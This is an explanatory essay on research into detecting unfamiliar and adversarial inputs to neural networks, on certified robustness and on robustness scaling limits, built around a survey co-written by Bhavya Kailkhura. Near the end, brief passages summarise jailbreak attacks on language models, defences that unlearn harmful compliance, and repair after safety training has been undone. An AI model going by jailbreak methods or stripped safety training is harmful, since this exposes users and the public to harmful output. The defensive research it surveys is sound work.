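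For text, Li and colleagues trained BART, a language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It classified 96.3% of ordinary examples correctly. They then tested whether several uncertainty-based detectors could flag examples from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. The thresholds were set to accept 95% of ordinary examples, so a detector that accepted examples at random at that rate would also accept about 95% of those from the other datasets. The detectors accepted more than 95% of the SNLI examples and more than 92% of the QNLI examples.

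The SNLI result may be less of a problem, because SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, though its sentences come from photograph captions. If BART labels these examples correctly, a user may want the detector to accept them. QNLI is a different task, in which the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. BART's three answers don't fit that task, so the detector clearly fails when it accepts 92% of the QNLI examples.

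The survey's definitions are harder to apply to a chatbot than to BART, which had a fixed set of answers here and a known set of training examples. A chatbot writes open-ended text and has usually been trained on a large part of the public web, so it's often unclear whether a request is in-distribution.

In control and planning, inputs also depend on one another. A self-driving car's steering affects what its cameras record next, so one missed anomaly can lead the car into a series of unfamiliar situations. A test on separate images would not measure that risk.

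### Evaluating detectors

Bulusu and colleagues warn that testing detectors on known kinds of anomaly encourages overfitting. Developers keep the methods and settings that work on the available anomalies, so the results overstate how well the detector will do on other kinds. ODIN, for example, did poorly when tuned on the wrong anomalies.

Li and colleagues found a likely reason in the networks' features. When they used known anomalies to choose which directions in the feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the directions that worked best for one set of anomalies made the score worse at detecting two other sets. Developers don't know which directions to keep because they can't tell in advance which anomalies will occur in use.

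Researchers have since built shared benchmarks, such as OpenOOD and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD tests for unfamiliar classes while avoiding changes that affect only appearance, which earlier benchmarks often mixed in. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet against several sets of anomalies. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, detectors based on the networks' logits also accepted more than 60% of the anomalies on average.

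The choice of ordinary images also affects the results. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so networks are uncertain which label to give them. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to separate just these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much better a detector could do. They trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both ordinary and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. A non-linear classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better, so "irreducible", their term for this remaining error, is too strong. The gap between their classifier and the best existing detector was larger, so there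 is room for improvement even with the same features.

Many adversarial-example detectors did well in their developers' tests but later failed adaptive evaluation, as Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He adds that detectors lack the strong guidelines and benchmarks that researchers have developed for robust classifiers.

### From failed heuristics to a theory of limits

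Bulusu and colleagues take this record as a reason to develop a theory. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. New attacks easily break most defences based on heuristics, which are plausible ideas without a proof.
2. A defence that survives every known attack may fail against the next one, so testing alone can't show that it is secure.
3. Unless researchers know what is possible, they can't tell whether a broken defence needs repair or was attempting the impossible.
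4. They therefore need a theory of when detection can work and why adversarial examples exist.

Bulusu and colleagues state the first and last steps, and connecting them requires something like the middle two. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, is an exception to the first step. It is also a heuristic, yet Tramèr calls it the only empirical defence that has stood the test of time. The record therefore shows that researchers need a better way to judge new heuristics, but not that every heuristic will fail. Kailkhura has responded by working on defences with proofs.

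The basic theoretical question about unfamiliar inputs is whether a detector can learn to recognise them from ordinary examples alone. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that this is impossible in several settings, though they note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which assumptions make such learning possible.

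| Assumption | Can a detector learn with enough examples? | Can one say in advance how many are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and unfamiliar inputs occupy separate regions | No | No |
| The regions are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a bounded size |
| The regions are separate, and either the ordinary or the unfamiliar inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a bounded size |
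| The regions are separate, and the ordinary one is convex (has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and the ordinary inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

Separate regions are not enough because unfamiliar inputs might lie in any of the gaps that always remain between training examples. A minimum distance τ between the regions solves this problem, because the detector can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. If τ is 1 and the training examples are the numbers 2, 2.5 and 4, it accepts everything from 1 to 5. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as the examples accumulate. However, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method is impractical for images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work as well as they do because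 real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like this minimum distance.

An accurate model of the ordinary data does not solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the ordinary inputs, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Scoring inputs by that model's probabilities gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating larger numbers as more anomalous gives 92%, but this requires knowing which side the unfamiliar inputs lie on.

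Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The best answer to their critique is that users also want to catch the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs. Magesh and colleagues allow for this by defining OOD inputs to include familiar ones that the model has failed to learn. But a dog that the network misclassifies as a cat is a failure under either definition.

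Tramèr proved that a detector of adversarial examples that is robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2. Suppose an attacker has changed a clean image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the label the detector gives it. If not, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. There must be one, because the clean image is in range. Any image the search finds is within ε of the clean image, so a robust detector must have given it the right label.

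The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is useful for checking claims about detectors. A detector that is 90% robust to changes of 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of 4/255, and the best known classifier was only about 79% robust to changes of that size. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. He doubts that unlimited computing time would make such classifiers possible, because lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no more data than the detector.

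The proof also applies to semi-supervised detectors of adversarial examples. Bulusu and colleagues could not find any such detectors and suggested developing them. The extra unlabelled data might well help if lack of data is the main obstacle. But a very robust semi-supervised detector would still imply that an equally surprising classifier exists.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many dimensions this set has. One of their measures is

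(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λs are the variances of the images along different directions. If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the result is 2.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently accepts exponentially more images as cats than people would. They call this exponential misalignment. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had the same problem. The set of images it matched to a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

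If the images that a network confidently calls cats fill nearly all of the image space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues found that the average squared distance from a random image to the set of such images falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises. They also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, although even the most robust were exponentially misaligned.

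The simplified model supports the direction of the effect but not its size. A change of 8/255 per pixel moves a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most about 3, far less than 50. It is also unclear whether high dimension causes the vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. If small adjustments are enough, the samples will be almost as varied as the noise, which alone would make the measured dimension high. In that case, high dimension and closeness to other images may be largely the same property, rather than a cause and its effect.

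Even so, the measurements show that a post-hoc detector would have to reject nearly all the images that the network confidently accepts, while still accepting the natural ones. Many of the images it would have to reject look like noise and may be easy, but adversarial examples look like ordinary photographs.

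## The survey's place in Kailkhura's work on reliable AI

Kailkhura studied deceptive data before he studied neural networks. He received his doctorate from Syracuse University in 2016 for the thesis *Distributed Inference and Learning with Adversarial Data*, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Bhavya Kailkhura*. Distributed inference means drawing a conclusion from many separate sources, such as using readings from many sensors to decide whether an aircraft is present. An attacker who controls some of the sensors can make them all report the same falsehood, unlike broken sensors, which may send wrong readings at random. In 2018 Kailkhura published a book on the subject, *Secure Networked Inference with Unreliable Data Sources*, with A. Vempaty and Pramod Varshney, later a co-author of the survey.

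Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, describes Kailkhura's graduate work as a search for reliable decisions when some data are "misleading, corrupted, or intentionally deceptive". The laboratory wrote this years later, and his later interests may have influenced the description, but it fits the titles of the thesis and the book. Kailkhura came to Livermore as an intern in 2015, returned as a postdoctoral researcher in 2016 and joined the staff in 2018.

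Someone with many sensors can compare the sensors' reports with one another, but an image classifier usually receives one image at a time, so a detector has to compare that image with the training data.

### Projecting a corrupted image

*MimicGAN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison by projection. Kailkhura co-wrote the paper, and the survey covers its method. The method starts with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator *G* learns to turn a list of numbers *z* into an image that a second network cannot distinguish from a real one. The images *G* can produce stand in for the data manifold. The usual way to project an image *Y* is to search for the *z* that makes *G*(*z*) most similar to *Y*.

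This search can fail if someone has rotated or cropped the image. A generator trained on upright faces has trouble producing a tilted one, so the search may settle on an upright face that happens to overlap with it but looks like someone else. Anirudh and colleagues therefore add a small network *f̂* that learns to imitate the corruption. For a batch of images with similar corruption, they look for the *f̂* and *z*ⱼ that minimise

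Σⱼ ‖*Y*ⱼ − *f̂*(*G*(*z*ⱼ))‖₁,

plus a small term that keeps the generated images realistic. In most of their experiments they alternate between 25 steps of adjusting *f̂* and 25 steps of adjusting the *z*ⱼ. If the faces in the batch are tilted, *f̂* learns to tilt, and *G* can go on producing upright faces. Nobody has to tell the method what the corruption is. It does need several images, typically eight to ten, because a single image does not reveal which of its features come from the corruption.

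To test the method as a detector, Anirudh and colleagues trained GANs on nine of the ten handwritten digits and used the tenth as the anomaly. The anomaly score was the distance between an image and its projection. The average AUROC over the ten choices of missing digit was 78%, compared with 50% for plain projection.

They also used projection to clean adversarial images. One attack cut the accuracy of a clothing-image classifier from 91.5% to 5.6%, and projecting the images before classifying them raised it to 72.2%. But when the attacker also took the GAN into account, accuracy was 31.1% with MimicGAN and 26.9% with no defence. That difference is about as large as the variation among the GANs they tried, so the defence did little against an attacker who knew about it.

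### From rejecting inputs to proving decisions safe

In *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2020 summary of Livermore project 20-ERD-014, Kailkhura promised models with "guaranteed robustness" and statistical methods for examining trained models. The survey comes first in the summary's list of publications. In the project's final report, which has the same title, he names two directions of research, certification (proving that a trained model is robust) and assured design (training models to be provably robust). Detection falls under neither, and the survey is the only one of the report's 16 papers with "detection" in its title.

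Kailkhura continued to work on detection after the survey. His publication list on dblp includes a 2021 paper on detecting shifts in graph data for safety-critical uses. But anyone who accepted the survey's closing argument for theory over heuristics would have good reason to put most of their effort into proofs.

A detector estimates whether an input is anomalous, whereas a certificate is a guarantee about the model. For a given input *x* and a set of allowed changes, the certificate proves that the model makes the same decision for *x* and for every input those changes can produce. If the allowed changes are up to ε per pixel, no attack within that limit can alter the decision. The certificate is also useful when *x* is itself an image altered within that limit, because the clean original is then within ε of *x* and the model would have made the same decision about it.

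The certificate shows that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. If a classifier of cats and dogs labels a teapot "cat", a certificate may well prove that no small change to the picture would alter the label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with proof that no allowed change would alter the label. Once a model is in use, nobody knows the right answers beforehand, so a certificate cannot replace a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

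A system could combine the two approaches by rejecting every input whose decision it cannot certify. An attacker limited to changes of size ε could then make the system reject an input but never make it act on a changed decision. But the system would also reject many harmless inputs.

### How auto_LiRPA certifies a decision

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which Kailkhura co-authored, introduced auto_LiRPA, a tool for such proofs. Nobody can test every allowed image, and computing the exact worst case is usually intractable, so the tool computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of another class. If the bound is above zero for every other class, no allowed change can alter the decision.

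Consider a toy network with two inputs and the margin

*m*(*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.5 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

ReLU is a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. At the point (1, 0.5), the margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.05.

Interval bound propagation is a simple method that calculates the range of each part separately. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 1.4 and 1.6. The margin is therefore at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 0, which does not prove that the margin is positive. This bound is too low because it is calculated with *x*₁ = 0.95 in the first term and *x*₁ = 1.05 in the second.

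Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of how each part depends on the inputs. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers in the allowed range, so they have no effect, and the margin is simply 1.5*x*₁ − 2.5*x*₂. The attacker does the most damage by lowering *x*₁ and raising *x*₂, which reduces the margin by 0.05 × (1.5 + 2.5) = 0.2. The minimum is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, which certifies the decision. In general, if a linear lower bound has weights *w* and constant *b*, its minimum around a point *x*₀ is

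*w*ᵀ*x*₀ + *b* − ε Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|.

In a real network, many ReLUs could receive either positive or negative numbers, so the tool encloses each of these ReLUs between two straight lines. For example, if *z* can range from −1 to 3, ReLU(*z*) is never above 0.75(*z* + 1) and never below *z*. The tool starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. Because these bounds are loose, the tool can fail to certify a decision even when no attack exists.

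Researchers previously had to derive these bounds by hand for each kind of network. Xu and colleagues automated the work, much as earlier software had automated the computation of gradients. Their tool also lets engineers train a network to have tight bounds. The researchers tested this on an LSTM, a kind of network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. After ordinary training, they could certify at most 0.6% of its decisions, even when the attacker could replace only one word with a synonym. When they trained it with the bounds, they could certify 76.6% with up to six replacements.

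Earlier training methods of this type needed a separate bound for each class, which made them impractical for data with hundreds of classes. Xu and colleagues instead bounded the training loss, a single number that measures the network's error. Their method took about three to five times as long as ordinary training.

### What the proofs cover

Xu and colleagues' results varied greatly with the data and the changes they allowed. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

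| Data | Allowed change | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 8/255 per pixel | 44–46% | 32–33% |
| Tiny ImageNet: 64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes | 1/255 per pixel | 21–28% | 13–16% |
| Downscaled ImageNet: 64 × 64 pixels, 1,000 classes | 1/255 per pixel | 16.2% | 8.7% |
| Film reviews, using a Transformer | Up to six synonyms | 78.5% | 77.4% |

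In a 2023 talk, *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, Kailkhura gave certified accuracies of about 32% for CIFAR-10 and 13–16% for "ImageNet". The "ImageNet" figures match the paper's results for Tiny ImageNet, a much easier test than the full 1,000-class ImageNet. For text, he gave about 23%, which matches the paper's error rates rather than its certified accuracies of about 77%.

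The CIFAR-10 result was a record in 2020, but the certified networks classified fewer than half of the images correctly, and the proofs covered a little over 70% of those. Ordinary classifiers now get nearly all CIFAR-10 images right when nobody is attacking them. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting such a weak classifier in a high-regret application. Certification is more promising for small networks, such as those in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In 2022 a verifier built on auto_LiRPA won an international competition for neural-network verification, and Kailkhura lists ACAS Xu among the tests on which it did best.

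Like the survey, Kailkhura's talk cites heuristic defences that were later broken, but he uses them to argue specifically for certification. Unlike any test of a detector, a proof holds against every attack within its limits, including attacks nobody has invented yet, regardless of the attacker's computing power.

But the proof covers only changes specified in advance. Kailkhura says the method can cover "any shift that can be modelled", such as small pixel changes, rotations and simple natural changes. His claim that it can guarantee a self-driving car will always stop at a stop sign goes too far, because the proof covers only specified changes to specified pictures of stop signs. It would not cover snow or a sticker unless someone had modelled them. Similarly, the proof for film reviews covers synonyms on a fixed list but not rephrased sentences.

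In an example from the same talk, Kailkhura's team used a light projector to make a coffee cup invisible to an object detector, and to make the detector mistake a cup for scissors. They did not need access to the detector. Projected light can presumably change pixels by far more than 8/255, so a certificate for changes up to that size would not have helped. A certificate would also not stop Goodfellow's attacker, who repeats an ordinary image that the classifier gets wrong.

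Certification is therefore the better choice when engineers can specify the changes they need to guard against, as they often can for sensor noise. Certificates don't cover inputs that nobody foresaw, so engineers have to rely on detectors for those, even though detectors often do badly on them.

### The limits of robustness

Even robustness to small, well-specified changes may have a ceiling. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why researchers had still not solved the problem for CIFAR-10. Kailkhura was one of the authors. They used adversarial training on models with 6 million to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted formulas for the loss. With perfect synthetic data, one of these becomes

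*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters and more data shrink the first two terms, but *E* remains.

The formulas helped them choose more efficient combinations of model size and data. Their best model classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. The previous record was about 71%. The 73.71% figure is much higher than the certified accuracy of 32–33%, but it measures resistance to known attacks and is not a proven guarantee.

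Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however large the models and datasets became. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Both predictions extrapolate a long way, since all their experiments together used a little over 10²² operations. The computing estimate also assumes the training methods of 2024, and better methods could reduce it greatly.

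Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, then each tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the team's best model. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like an object of another class. Excluding these images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

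If the three people got right every image that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full test would be about 90%. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. The attacks were also aimed at the model, so the figure does not measure how well people would resist attacks aimed at them.

The invalid images still raise a problem for certification. If changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can turn a recognisable horse into something people confidently call another animal, a classifier that provably answers "horse" throughout that range is wrong about some of the images. Perfect certified accuracy on this test would therefore be undesirable. Only changes that preserve the picture's meaning should be allowed, but that condition is much harder to define mathematically than a limit on each pixel.

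### Language models and Kailkhura's view of the risks

Much of Kailkhura's more recent work is about language models, and some of it, like the survey, deals with uncertainty. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, presents a way to estimate when a model's answer is unreliable. A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Averaging the uncertainty across tokens gives filler words as much weight as the few words that carry the meaning, so the method gives more weight to the relevant ones. In the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, uncertainty about "Sydney" matters far more than uncertainty about "the".

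Other papers deal with attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. In *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that certain layers of a model tend to produce words of agreement in response to harmful requests. They make those layers generate harmful text, then train the model to unlearn the behaviour. In tests on two models, this reduced the success of several leading attacks without making harmless answers less useful. The method is closer to assured design than to detection because it changes the model instead of screening its inputs, although it is supported by experiments rather than a proof.

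Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of a model's safety training affects only its choice of words. They found that these superficial changes account for a large part of alignment (training a model to follow human values and preferences), especially in safety tasks, while reasoning tasks also depend on deeper changes. The superficial part can be extracted and used to repair a model after someone has undone its safety training.

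Kailkhura has also continued to work with two of the survey's other authors, Bo Li and Dawn Song. All three contributed to *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), which examines whether language models remain trustworthy after engineers compress them to save computing power. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported on this work in August 2024, Kailkhura said of the technology that "we can make it better and safer".

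On the laboratory's profile page, Kailkhura describes intentional risks of AI, which come from adversaries who attack AI systems or poison their training data, and unintentional ones, which come from users who misunderstand how a system works or where it is likely to fail.

The profile page uses the same words as the survey, but "unintentional" has a different meaning there. In the survey, an unintentional anomaly is an unfamiliar input, whereas on the profile page the risk comes from the user's mistaken expectations. The Livermore project's final report is closer to the survey because it divides changes in the data into intentionally crafted perturbations and benign natural corruptions. These similarities don't show that the later statement came from the survey. Kailkhura was already working on deceptive data at Syracuse, and the distinction between accidents and attacks is common throughout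 engineering.
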